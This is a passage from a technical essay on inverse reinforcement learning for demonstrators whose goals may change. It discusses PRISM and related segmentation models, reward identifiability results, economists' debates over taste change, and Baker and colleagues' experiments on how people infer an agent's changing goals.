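Here $V_k(s')$ is the maximum of $Q_k$ over the actions available in the next state $s'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states. The same $k$ appears on both sides, so all later states are also valued in mode $k$. The equation doesn't include the network's switching probabilities. In the café mode, the woman therefore acts as if she will always want to go to the café, even if the network gives a probability close to 1 that she will want to go home a moment later.

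A demonstrator who foresaw her changes of mode and cared about the later rewards would need a different equation. If $\Lambda_{kj}$ is the probability that mode $j$ follows mode $k$, one version is

$$Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \Lambda_{kj}\,V_j(s')\right]$$

The values of all the modes depend on one another, so it's no longer possible to fit each reward separately. If no mode ever ends, the equation reduces to the one PRISM uses.

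Suppose the woman is at square 2 in the café mode and knows that from the next step on she will want to go home. The café is two steps away, so she can't get there in time. Under the second equation, a step right is worth 9 and a step left is worth 7.29, so with $\beta = 1$ she goes right about 85% of the time. Under PRISM's equation, she goes left about 85% of the time. If she goes right, PRISM will tend to assign that step to the home mode and so place the change one step too early.

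She might also use foresight to resist the change. If she expects to lose interest in the café, she might pay for her coffee in advance so that she goes in anyway. She would then be judging the future by her present reward while expecting to act on a different one. Modeling this requires another equation, which would also have to include the other mode.

Like PRISM, the other models assume that the agent plans as if its present reward were permanent. In hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the mode is the same on both sides of each Bellman equation, and the model uses its matrix of switching probabilities only to infer which mode was active when. Dynamic IRL replaces the mode with a time index, which is also the same on both sides, so the agent plans at each moment as if its present weights will never change. This may be a milder distortion, because the best guess of a randomly drifting weight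 is its present value. But the model still cannot represent an animal that drinks before a long trip because it expects to be thirsty later.

Ke and colleagues' description of SWIRL implies that it treats the current reward as permanent. They model each stretch of behaviour as a decision process with its own reward and derive the policy from that reward by soft Q-iteration, a similar calculation that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. The decision process with hidden modes that they start from does include changes of mode, and a planner could take them into account. Michini and How also treat each subgoal as permanent, because the likelihood of each action depends only on its value for reaching the current subgoal.

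| Model | What has its own reward | How the active reward changes | What the agent assumes when it plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory clustering (Babes and colleagues) | A group of whole trajectories | Not within a trajectory | One reward throughout |
| Bayesian nonparametric IRL (Michini and How) | A group of steps | Restaurant process, ignoring time order | The current subgoal is permanent |
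| Dynamic IRL | Each moment, as a mixture of goal maps | Weights drift randomly | The current weights are permanent |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | A mode | Markov chain | The current mode is permanent |
| SWIRL | A mode | Markov chain that also depends on the state | The current mode is permanent (inferred from the description) |
| PRISM | A mode | Recurrent network | The current mode is permanent |

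The last five models assume that the demonstrator does not plan across the boundary between segments, so they cannot be used to test whether the demonstrator planned ahead.

These models may still fit such a demonstrator well, by treating the effects of her foresight as part of the reward. In the example with two keys, the agent takes the farther key because it is closer to the door. A model with a separate "key" mode can reproduce this choice by giving the farther key a reward at least 1.23 times as large as the nearer key's. The fitted reward then includes some of the key's exit value. If someone moves the door, the agent may switch keys, but the model will still predict the original choice.

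The coffee robot shows how a mode differs from a stage of a reward machine. In the first stage of its task, the robot gets no reward, and it goes to the coffee only because it can get a reward in the next stage. If the first stage were a permanent mode with the same zero reward, every action would have zero value and the robot would move at random. So PRISM can explain the walk to the coffee only by adding a reward for coffee that isn't in the true task.

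This matters more when modes are short. Sheng and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.97 in their experiments with real recordings, so a reward 33 steps away keeps more than a third of its value. If a mode lasts several hundred steps, the agent can usually ignore what follows until the mode is nearly over. If it lasts ten steps, most of what a patient planner cares about comes after the mode ends.

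Tests on simulated data don't reveal the problem, because the simulated agents satisfy the same assumption. Ashwood and colleagues generate trajectories from dynamic IRL's own policy equation. Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues both use agents that switch between two ready-made policies, neither of which takes the other into account. Good results show that the methods can recover rewards from agents without this kind of foresight.

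### How many modes?

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. PRISM needs a finite list of states and actions, so they passed each camera image through a pretrained vision model and sorted the results into 2,048 clusters, which served as states. They sorted the arm's movements into 32 kinds of action. With four modes, the method found the phases described in the first section: approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. The boundaries were sharp and consistent across different objects and settings, even though they used no penalty for frequent switching in this experiment.

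These modes seem like phases of one task. Someone who grasps a pot to put it on a stove may already turn the gripper so that the pot will be easier to set down. PRISM has to explain that turn using only the rewards of the grasping mode.

To compare different numbers of modes, Sheng and colleagues used the held-out log-likelihood. This is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to actions in recordings it wasn't fitted to, and values closer to zero are better. The results on BridgeData were as follows:

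| Number of modes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

If these are averages per action, the typical probability of the observed action rises from about 16% with two modes to 44% with six. The score shows no sign of levelling off, so it gives no reason to stop at four or six. Sheng and colleagues presented four because with five or more the segments became very short and the new modes captured brief adjustments of the gripper. Stopping while the modes still have recognisable names is a sensible way to produce a readable summary, but it doesn't establish how many objectives the operator had.

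Testing on new recordings protects against fitting the noise in the old ones, but not against dividing one task into ever finer phases, because those phases recur in the new recordings too. If every operator slows down just before closing the gripper, a separate mode for slowing down will improve the predictions, even though nobody wants to slow down for its own sake.

Extra modes can also make up for information missing from the state. Two similar camera images may fall into the same cluster even though the gripper holds an object in one and is empty in the other. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering introduces errors. When the state doesn't show whether the gripper is full, a model with one reward must use the same policy in both situations, but a model with several modes can use the earlier part of the recording to tell them apart. Some of the rise from −2.52 may come from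 recovering this missing information.

The score may also be partly circular. In PRISM's experiments with finite states, the network that assigns the modes takes the state and action at each step as input, including the action the model is scored on predicting. Suppose one mode always goes left and another always goes right. A network that receives the action as input can give all its weight to the matching mode, so every observed action gets a probability of 1 even though the model has predicted nothing. More modes would let the network match more actions this way. It's unclear how much of the improvement on BridgeData comes from this, but the score would be more convincing if the network's input excluded the current action.

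Model fit may not identify the true number of components. Ashwood and colleagues simulated data with two goal maps and found that models with two and three maps predicted held-out trajectories equally well. They continued with two so they could compare the results with the maps used in the simulation. Differences in fit can also come from the fitting technique. Zhu and colleagues' method predicted behaviour better than dynamic IRL even when both had only one reward, probably because it solves for the reward more exactly.

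Zhu and colleagues recommend that researchers set the number of intentions themselves, according to their expertise and the "level of abstraction" that interests them. This is reasonable if the modes are a way of describing behaviour, because "reach, grasp and carry" and "move the pot" can both correctly describe the same recording. A researcher who chooses the first description need not claim that there are three objectives. A method by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay uses a different criterion, minimising the number of switches instead of maximising the fit.

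A model can find modes without fitting any rewards. Neuroscientists often use autoregressive hidden Markov models, which divide an animal's movements into recurring patterns and predict each position from the one before. Ke and colleagues show that, when each action leads to one definite next state and different actions lead to different states, such a model has the same structure as a version of SWIRL without history dependence. But it learns each mode's policy directly, while SWIRL derives the policy from a reward. A better fit from adding modes is therefore evidence for several policies, but not necessarily for several objectives, because a single objective can require several policies when the state leaves out the agent's progress.

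### Several rewards for one task

The number of fitted rewards can also exceed the number of tasks because the same task can be done in different ways. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) gives a clear example, although its method groups whole trajectories and doesn't look for changes within them. Most methods infer which reward would have produced a trajectory. This one first trains a neural network to give similar summaries to similar trajectories, then groups the summaries, and only afterwards fits a reward to each group.

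One test used a simulated arm that had to move its fingertip to a target. There were six versions of the task, with 100 demonstrations of each, but the method found twelve groups. It had split each version in two by which way the elbow bent. The true reward depends on the distance from the fingertip to the target, not on which way the elbow bends.

Mone and colleagues consider this a success because the method found a real difference that was not in the labels, and a user could now choose which way the elbow should bend. Their definition of a mode is also broad enough to include it, since a mode's reward can represent both the task and the strategy for carrying it out. But the twelve modes do not correspond to twelve objectives, because the reward fitted to the elbow-up trajectories penalises the elbow-down position, and the demonstrator had no such preference.

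The twelve separate rewards matched the true rewards less closely than combined ones did. They measured this with a distance between reward functions on which 0 means perfect agreement after standardisation. With the better of their two reward-learning techniques, the twelve separate rewards had an average distance of 0.71 from the truth. When they combined the two rewards for each target by taking the larger value at each point, the distance fell to 0.54. A rival method that they had told to look for six modes also did better than the twelve separate rewards, at 0.62, although it sorted the trajectories less accurately.

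The same thing can happen within a single demonstration. If the arm started with its elbow bent one way and the bend switched direction halfway through, a segmentation method could find two modes and fit a different reward to each, even though the target stayed the same.

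## Can recorded behaviour alone settle the matter?

With enough recordings of the same task, an observer could learn at most how likely the demonstrator is to take each action in each state at each moment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions are compatible with those probabilities. Their results imply that behaviour can sometimes rule out one fixed reward, but only if the observer has already decided what the state contains and how the demonstrator plans.

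### Some changing reward always fits

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) applies the result to tasks with a fixed number of steps, $T$, and a reward that may differ from step to step. The demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy with $\beta = 1$, and the value of a state is a smooth maximum of its action values.

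Take any policy that gives every action some probability at every step. Then choose any numbers at all as the values $\nu_t(s)$ of the states, except that $\nu_T$ must be zero because nothing follows the last step. Exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with those values:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu_{t+1}(s')\right]$$

The first term on the right measures how likely the demonstrator is to take action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. It is zero for an action she is certain to take and very negative for one she hardly ever takes. The second term is the value of being in $s$ at that step, and the third is the discounted average value of the state the action leads to. The reward accounts for whatever part of her choice the values don't explain.

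Suppose the woman on the five-square street steps left from square 2 with probability 85% and right with probability 15%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.16 and −1.90. If all the values are zero, these are also the rewards, and she goes left because she likes going left. Now suppose square 1 has a value of 5 at the second step. The reward for going left falls to −4.66 (−0.16 minus 0.9 × 5), and the reward for either action at square 1 on the next step rises by 5. She now dislikes the step left and takes it only to get to square 1. Her probabilities are the same in both cases, so no number of recordings could show whether she steps left for its own sake or to get to square 1.

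Cao and colleagues say the ambiguity arises because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to. Setting all the state values to zero assumes the demonstrator looks only one step ahead, and they say many IRL methods tacitly do this.

The observer can choose one number for each state and step. Changing these numbers adds a bonus to the reward of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell studied, except that the potential can vary over time. So infinitely many changing rewards explain whatever the demonstrator does.

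### A constant reward can fail

We can use the formula to test whether the reward is fixed. Suppose someone chooses tea or coffee every morning, and her choice has no effect on later mornings. Both actions then lead to the same next state, so its value cancels when we compare them, and the logarithm of the odds of tea must equal the reward for tea minus the reward for coffee. If she chooses tea 80% of the time in January and 20% of the time in February, this difference must be 1.39 in January and −1.39 in February, so no constant reward can explain both months.

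Most cases are less simple, because a constant reward can also produce behaviour that varies with time. The worker in the second section picks up a coin early and leaves an identical one when her deadline is near. So a change of behaviour refutes a constant reward only if a constant reward couldn't have produced it.

Such changes are easy to find. Shehab and colleagues use a grid of 25 squares, with five actions and 50 steps. The formula gives one equation for each combination of square, action and step:

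| Reward | Unknown rewards | Unknown values | Total unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May change at every step | 6,250 | 1,250 | 7,500 | 6,250 |
| Constant | 125 | 1,250 | 1,375 | 6,250 |

A changing reward leaves 1,250 numbers free, so one that fits always exists, but with a constant reward there are far more equations than unknowns. Any policy that a constant reward can produce on this grid can be described with 125 numbers, while an arbitrary policy takes 5,000 (four independent probabilities for each square and step). Almost all policies therefore fit no constant reward.

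Cao and colleagues show that when a constant reward does fit, it is often the only one that does, apart from versions that add the same amount to every reward. This is because of the deadline. The choice at the last step depends only on the immediate reward, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards, so comparing them separates the immediate reward from the effect of later ones. In a grid like this one, but without chance movements, nine steps are enough if the demonstrator starts in a corner and may stand still.

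The result requires a moment when the demonstrator could be on any square. This condition fails on a board where every move is between a black square and a white one. On such a board, an observer could add $c$ to the reward on every black square and subtract $c/\gamma$ from the reward on every white square without affecting any choice, because all paths from a given square visit the colours in the same order.

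Without a deadline, the test cannot rule out a constant reward if the demonstrator always acts with the same probabilities in the same state. Some constant reward fits whatever those probabilities are, and there is again one free number for each state. Only a change over time in how she acts in the same state can count against a constant reward.

### The fewest changes that fit

Once a constant reward has failed, the observer can look for the changing reward with the fewest switches. Shehab and colleagues show how to find it exactly. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step:

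1. It finds the longest stretch at the end of the task that a single constant reward can explain.
2. It places a switch at the beginning of that stretch and works out the value of each state there.
3. It treats those values as the exit values of the preceding stretch and repeats the search.

The algorithm finds where a stretch begins by halving the range of possible starting points with each check, so a 50-step task needs about six checks per switch instead of up to 50. It can safely make each stretch as long as possible because a reward that explains a stretch also explains any part of it, so a shorter stretch would never reduce the number of switches needed before it.

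For this to work, the algorithm's choice among fitting rewards for the later stretches must not matter, even though different choices give the earlier stretch different exit values. The published proof of this point changes the reward at only one step of the earlier stretch, so the reward is no longer constant. The claim is still correct, because adding a bonus with the same potential at every step turns a constant reward that fits one set of exit values into a constant reward that fits another. Whether one reward can explain a stretch therefore doesn't depend on what the demonstrator expects afterwards.

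In a test of the algorithm, Shehab and colleagues divided the 50 steps at five random points and gave each interval its own reward. The first assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every pair of square and action. Each later one added random amounts to the one before, with an upper limit that ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. They repeated the test with ten such sequences:

| Recordings | Average switches found (true number: 5) | Agreement with the true intervals |
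|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 million | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 4 million | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8 million | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random labels. With the exact policy, the algorithm also found all five switches.

The method needs so many recordings because it must allow for error in its estimates of the policy. If the demonstrator visits all squares equally often, 200,000 recordings provide 8,000 observations of each square at each step. For an action she takes a fifth of the time, the method tolerates an error of about 0.14 in the logarithm of its probability. With that margin, it can easily miss a change of 0.1 in some rewards. With 8 million recordings, the margin shrinks to about 0.02.

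Shehab and colleagues report that their algorithm never found more switches than had occurred, and they consider a simpler explanation appropriate when data are scarce. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it also means that finding one constant reward in a small dataset is poor evidence that the reward never changed.

The random rewards in this test have no structure, whereas a person's preferences for different actions on different squares are related. An observer who could assume that the reward mixed a few known goals would have far fewer numbers to estimate and might need much less data. But real recordings are much scarcer, and a single demonstration shows only one action in one state at each step. Since a Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability, one recording can make a constant reward improbable but can't strictly refute it.

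The test also depends on how the demonstrator plans. In this model, she knows from the first step how her reward will change and takes all the later rewards into account. In PRISM and similar models, she instead treats her current reward as permanent.

Because of this foresight, the switches that the algorithm counts aren't necessarily reward changes as the first section defined them. They may be parts of a schedule the demonstrator wanted all along. Someone who wants to eat at noon and sleep at midnight has a reward that switches during the day, but she ranks complete days the same way from morning to night. Likewise, any demonstrator who plans for the whole sequence of rewards from the beginning always ranks histories by the same sum.

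Learning is another reason why behaviour might not fit a constant reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) observe an agent whose reward stays the same while its policy changes through learning. They group neighbouring recordings, estimate a policy for each group, and look for the reward that would have moved the agent from each policy to the next. To do this, they must know the kind of learning rule the agent uses and its step size. An observer who assumed that the agent had planned optimally throughout might instead take these policy changes as evidence that its reward had changed.

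### What may count as state

Even a correct refutation applies only to rewards on a particular set of states. As the first section explained, adding a variable for what the demonstrator currently wants turns any changing reward into a fixed one. If $r_z(s,a)$ is the reward in mode $z$, the fixed reward on this augmented state is

$$R\big((s,z),a\big) = r_z(s,a)$$

If the current state, mode and action determine the probabilities of the next state and mode, the process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward.

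Including the time in the state has the same effect. The 25 squares become 1,250 combinations of square and step, and a fixed reward on those combinations has 6,250 entries, one for each number in the changing reward. So any policy that fits no constant reward on the squares fits a fixed reward on the combinations. An even more general method, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, is to put the agent's whole history in the state. No history occurs twice in one recording, so the agent can never act differently in the same state.

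Some fixed-reward explanations can still be tested. Suppose the observer adds a thirst variable with three levels and can measure it. The model then has 75 states, a constant reward has 4,125 unknowns (including the values), and the policy supplies 18,750 equations. The explanation can fail, for example if the animal behaves differently on two occasions when its thirst, its location and the time remaining are the same. If the observer can't measure thirst and may assign any level at any moment, "thirsty" plays the same role as a mode, and the test can rule out little. The strength of the test depends on whether something other than the behaviour being explained constrains the extra variable.

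### The same dispute about tastes

Economists have argued about this problem for decades, calling it taste change. Their usual test relies on revealed preference, the idea that if someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she prefers the first.

Suppose the tea and coffee drinker has 10 to spend each month. In January tea costs 1 a cup and coffee costs 2, and she buys two cups of tea and four of coffee. In February the prices are swapped, and she buys four cups of tea and two of coffee. At January's prices, January's bundle costs 10 and February's would cost 8, so she turns down February's bundle although it is cheaper. In February she turns down January's bundle, which is then the cheaper one. No fixed ranking of the two bundles fits both choices if she prefers more to less and doesn't make mistakes.

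But the test may be unable to detect a change. Suppose she has 10 to spend. If both drinks cost 1 in January, she might buy three cups of tea and seven of coffee. If coffee then rises to 2, she might buy six of tea and two of coffee. January's bundle would now cost 17, which she can't afford, so the choices are consistent with one ranking. She may have responded only to the price, or her tastes may have changed as well.

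A failed test isn't conclusive either, because the alternatives may not be what the economist thinks they are. Perhaps February was colder and she wanted hot drinks she could sip all day. Then "four cups of tea in January" and "four cups of tea in February" are different goods, and her choices are consistent with a fixed preference.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, recommend this kind of answer as a general policy. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, both understood broadly. One of their examples comes from Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker say the listener wants musical appreciation, which she produces from her time and her skill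 as a listener. Listening builds up this skill, which they call consumption capital. An hour of music then yields more appreciation, which lowers the price of appreciation in this broad sense. She therefore consumes more of it, although her preferences between appreciation and other things haven't changed.

Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria later takes more heroin. If a dose gives two units of euphoria at first and only one later, a user who goes from three doses to four gets four units instead of six. Heroin use rises and euphoria falls, though the user still ranks euphoria the same against everything else.

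In IRL terms, consumption capital is an extra state variable. A critic in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker define changes of taste out of existence by treating them all as changes in capital. The objection is right when the behaviour is the only evidence for the capital. But Stigler and Becker tie the capital to past consumption and draw predictions from it. For example, a price rise should reduce consumption only a little for a harmful addiction but a lot for a beneficial one such as music. If the predictions failed, that would count against this use of capital, though an economist could always try another variable.

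Stigler and Becker write that their thesis, that tastes never change, "does not permit of direct proof," and they ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. Economists may well do better work if they keep looking for explanations in prices and incomes, but that gives an observer of one demonstrator no reason to assume that her objective stayed the same.

### Counting rationales

The opposite approach allows several preferences and tries to use as few as possible. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider someone who chooses one item from every possible menu drawn from $N$ alternatives. A single ranking explains all her choices exactly when any item she picks from a menu is also her pick from every smaller menu that contains it. If she breaks this rule, the economist can use several rankings and require each choice to be the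 best on its menu according to at least one of them.

Multiple rankings can always explain a person's choices, because each choice can have its own ranking. Kalai and colleagues therefore judge such an explanation by the smallest number of rankings needed. They show that $N - 1$ rankings are always enough for $N$ alternatives, and that as $N$ grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need that many. With a hundred alternatives, we therefore learn something substantial about the person if two rankings are enough, but nothing from an explanation that uses 99.

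Even the smallest number of rankings that explains a person's choices can overstate how many sets of tastes the person has. In one of their examples, taken from Luce and Raiffa, a customer chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. But the customer may have the same tastes throughout and take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to be trusted with a steak. If so, the menu changed her beliefs, as the notice on the café door did in the earlier example.

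Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake is a harder case. Explaining her choices among $N$ slices takes about $\log_2 N$ rankings, so three for eight slices and four for sixteen. Yet she may have one simple aim, to get as much cake as she can without looking greedy. The count rises because ranking slices by size leaves out how her choice will look to others. An IRL method that works with an incomplete set of states has the same problem.

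Kalai and colleagues also describe a person who chooses the most moral option if it is moral enough, and otherwise chooses whatever benefits her most. One ranking accounts for her choices, even though the description involves two goals. It places all options above the moral threshold first, in order of how moral they are, followed by the rest in order of how much they benefit her. If she instead chooses what benefits her most whenever the most moral option would hurt her too much, one ranking usually isn't enough, because adding a third option can change which of the other two she chooses.

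Sometimes several aims influence every choice. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate from the list would take between 9,400 and 9,901 rankings for 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed aims, which the voter balances each time, might explain these choices better. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies models in which several utility functions contribute to each choice. So the best alternative to explaining demonstrations with one simple reward may be a trade-off that is present at every step, with no switching.

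### Planning and reward together

Suppose everyone agrees on what the state contains. The observer still has to make an assumption about how the demonstrator plans. Combined with the question of whether her reward is fixed, this gives four cases:

| | Plans each segment separately | Plans across the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward fixed** | An agent that wants to open a door takes the nearest key | The same agent takes a farther key because it is closer to the door |
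| **Reward changes** | A woman walks to a café and no longer wants to go in when she arrives | A law student who expects to lose interest in law takes courses for another career |

The two cases in the right-hand column can produce exactly the same behaviour. Let $r_t$ be what the law student will care about in year $t$, and suppose she chooses her courses to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. A classmate has always wanted to study law for three years and then do something else. Her reward is fixed but depends on the year, with $R((s,t),a) = r_t(s,a)$. Every possible history has the same total for both students, so they make each choice with the same probability. The first student may feel today that a lifetime in law would be better, and in that sense her reward will change, but that feeling never affects what she does as long as she defers to her future tastes.

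If she tried to resist the change, that would affect her behaviour. She might, for example, sign a contract now that made it expensive to leave the law. A perfect planner with one fixed reward normally has no reason to limit its own options. An observer could still explain the contract with a fixed reward by assuming that she likes being committed, but would need independent evidence for that.

The left-hand column has a similar problem. An agent that pursues a fixed objective one part at a time heads for the key without regard to the door, and then heads for the door. Within each part, it solves the equation that PRISM uses for each mode, with a reward for completing that part. An agent that wanted only the key and then unexpectedly came to want only the door would solve the same equations. If both agents switch when they pick up the key, each recording has the same probability under both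 explanations. The explanations can differ in when the switch happens, because a desire can end at any point, not just when a part of the task is complete.

A recording therefore gives more evidence about the columns than about the rows. Taking the farther key suggests planning across the boundary, but it's compatible with either a fixed or a changing reward. Even the evidence of planning depends on which rewards the observer allows, because a model without foresight can explain the same choice by giving the farther key a larger reward, as the previous section showed.

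A model with foresight can also reproduce behaviour from a change that took the demonstrator by surprise. In the previous section's example, the woman at square 2 will want to go home from the next step on. If she doesn't foresee this, she steps left about 85% of the time. A model with a fixed reward and full foresight can match that only if the step left earns 3.42 more than the step right at that moment. Half of this difference produces her preference for going left, and the other half makes up for the longer walk home.

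### Whether simplicity can decide

Simplicity is a reason to doubt a special reward for one pointless step, which seems contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity alone isn't enough when we know neither the demonstrator's reward nor how she plans. They define a planner as any rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward together explain her behaviour if the planner produces her policy when given that reward.

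Without further restrictions, any reward at all can explain any policy, since a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. One might hope that a preference for short descriptions would eliminate such tricks. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and consider three absurd explanations:

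- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed policy
- a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does in each state, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for whatever she does, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward

Given a planner and a reward that explain the policy, a short additional program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can then construct any one of the absurd explanations from the policy. Each absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. By a similar argument, reversing both the reward and the planner's treatment of it adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. So we can't use simplicity even to determine whether the woman likes coffee or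 hates it and plans to get what she hates.

The second absurd explanation treats every action as its own goal, which takes segmentation to the extreme. A preference for simplicity alone gives us no reason to reject it in favour of explaining the behaviour by a letter to post or a change of mind.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the explanations we would find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of human planning must include many details about human error. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their case is plausible, but they present it only as a conjecture.

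The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language that represented the true explanation by a single character, that explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to languages in which operations such as "apply the planner" and "take the largest" are short. Ordinary languages meet that condition, so the dependence on language does little to weaken their claim.

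A better reply is to limit which planners the observer considers. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires allowing any planner, but the table allows only four cases. Simplicity can help the observer choose among a few specified planners. With foresight, the woman's last step towards the café needs a special reward, while without foresight a plain reward for reaching the café is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that some restriction like this is necessary. They call such restrictions normative assumptions, and they think people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. But they argue that observation alone can't supply these assumptions.

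The answer also depends on what the observer can assume about how the demonstrators plan. Cao and colleagues prove that if demonstrators are known to follow Boltzmann policies, their behaviour under two known discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies a shared reward up to a constant. If their way of planning is completely unknown, adding environments doesn't solve the problem, because their behaviour in each one is also consistent with a planner that ignores rewards.

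*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies a case between these extremes, in which several experts share one reward but have different, unknown discount factors. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward reproduces the experts' policies or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong one. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, a reward could fit the policies only within a small range of discount factors, so the data could largely determine both the reward and the discount factors.

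An observer could try the same approach on one demonstrator by treating the early and late parts of her behaviour as two experts, given enough recordings of each. If no single reward fitted both parts under any pair of discount factors, that would be evidence that her reward had changed, or that the state or the model of her planning was wrong. If one did fit, she might have kept the same reward and become more patient. But Yao and colleagues assume that all their experts share a reward, so a good fit wouldn't show that hers had stayed the same.

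## How do people tell a changed mind from a step in a plan?

Armstrong and Mindermann think people share assumptions about one another. If they do, experiments with human observers can show what a few of those assumptions are. Baker and colleagues ran three such experiments, in which people watched dots move through simple mazes and judged where the dots were going. The researchers then compared these judgments with models of an observer, including one that allows for changes of mind and another that allows for subgoals.

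### Four models of an observer

In all four models, the agent pays a small cost for each move until it reaches its goal, and it follows a Boltzmann policy. The models differ in the goals they allow:

- M1 allows one goal, a single location that the agent pursues until it gets there. It can explain a detour only as noise.
- M2 allows the goal to change after any step, with a fixed probability.
- M3 allows a subgoal, a location that the agent visits on the way to its final goal.
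- H (for "heuristic") considers only the latest movement. It is the extreme case of M2, in which the agent picks a new goal at random after every step.

Suppose an observer thinks the odds are 20 to 1 that a dot is heading for A rather than B, and the dot then takes a step that is ten times as likely if it is heading for B. Under M1, A is still ahead at 2 to 1. Under M2 with a switching probability of 0.25, the observer first allows for the chance that the dot has just picked its goal again, which lowers the probability of A from 95% to 84%. The step then raises the probability of B to 66%. Under H, which uses only the last step, the probability of B is 91%.

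The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Baker and colleagues used cross-validation so that a model would not score higher just because it was flexible.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 16 | 23 |
| What they judged | The goal now, partway along a path | The goal at an earlier moment | The route on a future trip |
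| M1 (one goal) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2 (changing goal) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3 (subgoal) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H (latest movement) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

### The shortcut not taken

In the first experiment, participants saw 99 short animations of a moving dot. They were told that each dot was an intelligent alien moving toward a goal, and that aliens could pass through gaps in walls but not through the walls themselves. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places, A, B and C.

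A wall rose from the bottom edge of the maze, with A in the upper corner beyond it and B in the lower corner. When the wall was solid, an alien going to either corner had to go round the top, so people rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal until it had passed the wall. In other animations, a gap in the wall gave a shorter way to B. If the alien went round the top anyway, people thought B less likely well before the alien reached the far side. Its path was the same as with the solid wall, so the evidence against B was that it hadn't taken the shortcut.

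The models' predictions also differed on these animations. When the alien was just past the wall, its latest moves fit A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely because they remembered the gap, which H did not predict. If the next step then went clearly toward B, people switched to B at once, whereas M1 still rated A more likely and M3 shifted only weakly toward B. M2 matched both judgments. On most other animations all four models made similar predictions, which is why even M1 reached 0.82.

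M2 fitted best with a switching probability of 0.25, which Baker and colleagues describe as low. But if the alien picks among the three places at random at each switch, and so keeps its old goal a third of the time, a goal would last only six steps on average, and many of the paths had 13 or more. It seems unlikely that people expected the alien to change goals that often. The switching probability also controls how quickly the model discounts earlier steps, so it may reflect how people weigh old evidence more than how often they expect goals to change.

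### Looking back along the path

When an observer's rating moves from A to B, the observer may think that the alien has changed its goal, or that it was going to B all along and the earlier guess was wrong. Judgments about the present goal can't distinguish these two explanations. The second experiment therefore showed people the path up to its last judgment point, marked an earlier point on it, and asked what the alien's goal was at that earlier point. There were 95 of these animations, based on the same mazes and paths.

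An observer who believes in one fixed goal should give the same answer for every point on a path. M1 and M3 do this. They did badly because people's answers varied along the path, as M2 and H predict.

That is evidence that people can attribute changing goals, but the task made this the natural answer. Participants read that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", and then rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at the marked point. Asking about one moment suggests that the answer might differ at another. The task also put M3 at a disadvantage, because participants could choose only among the lettered places. Someone who thought the alien was going to an unmarked spot above the wall before continuing to B could not say so. Some participants may also have reported what they would have guessed at the time, without using the rest of the path.

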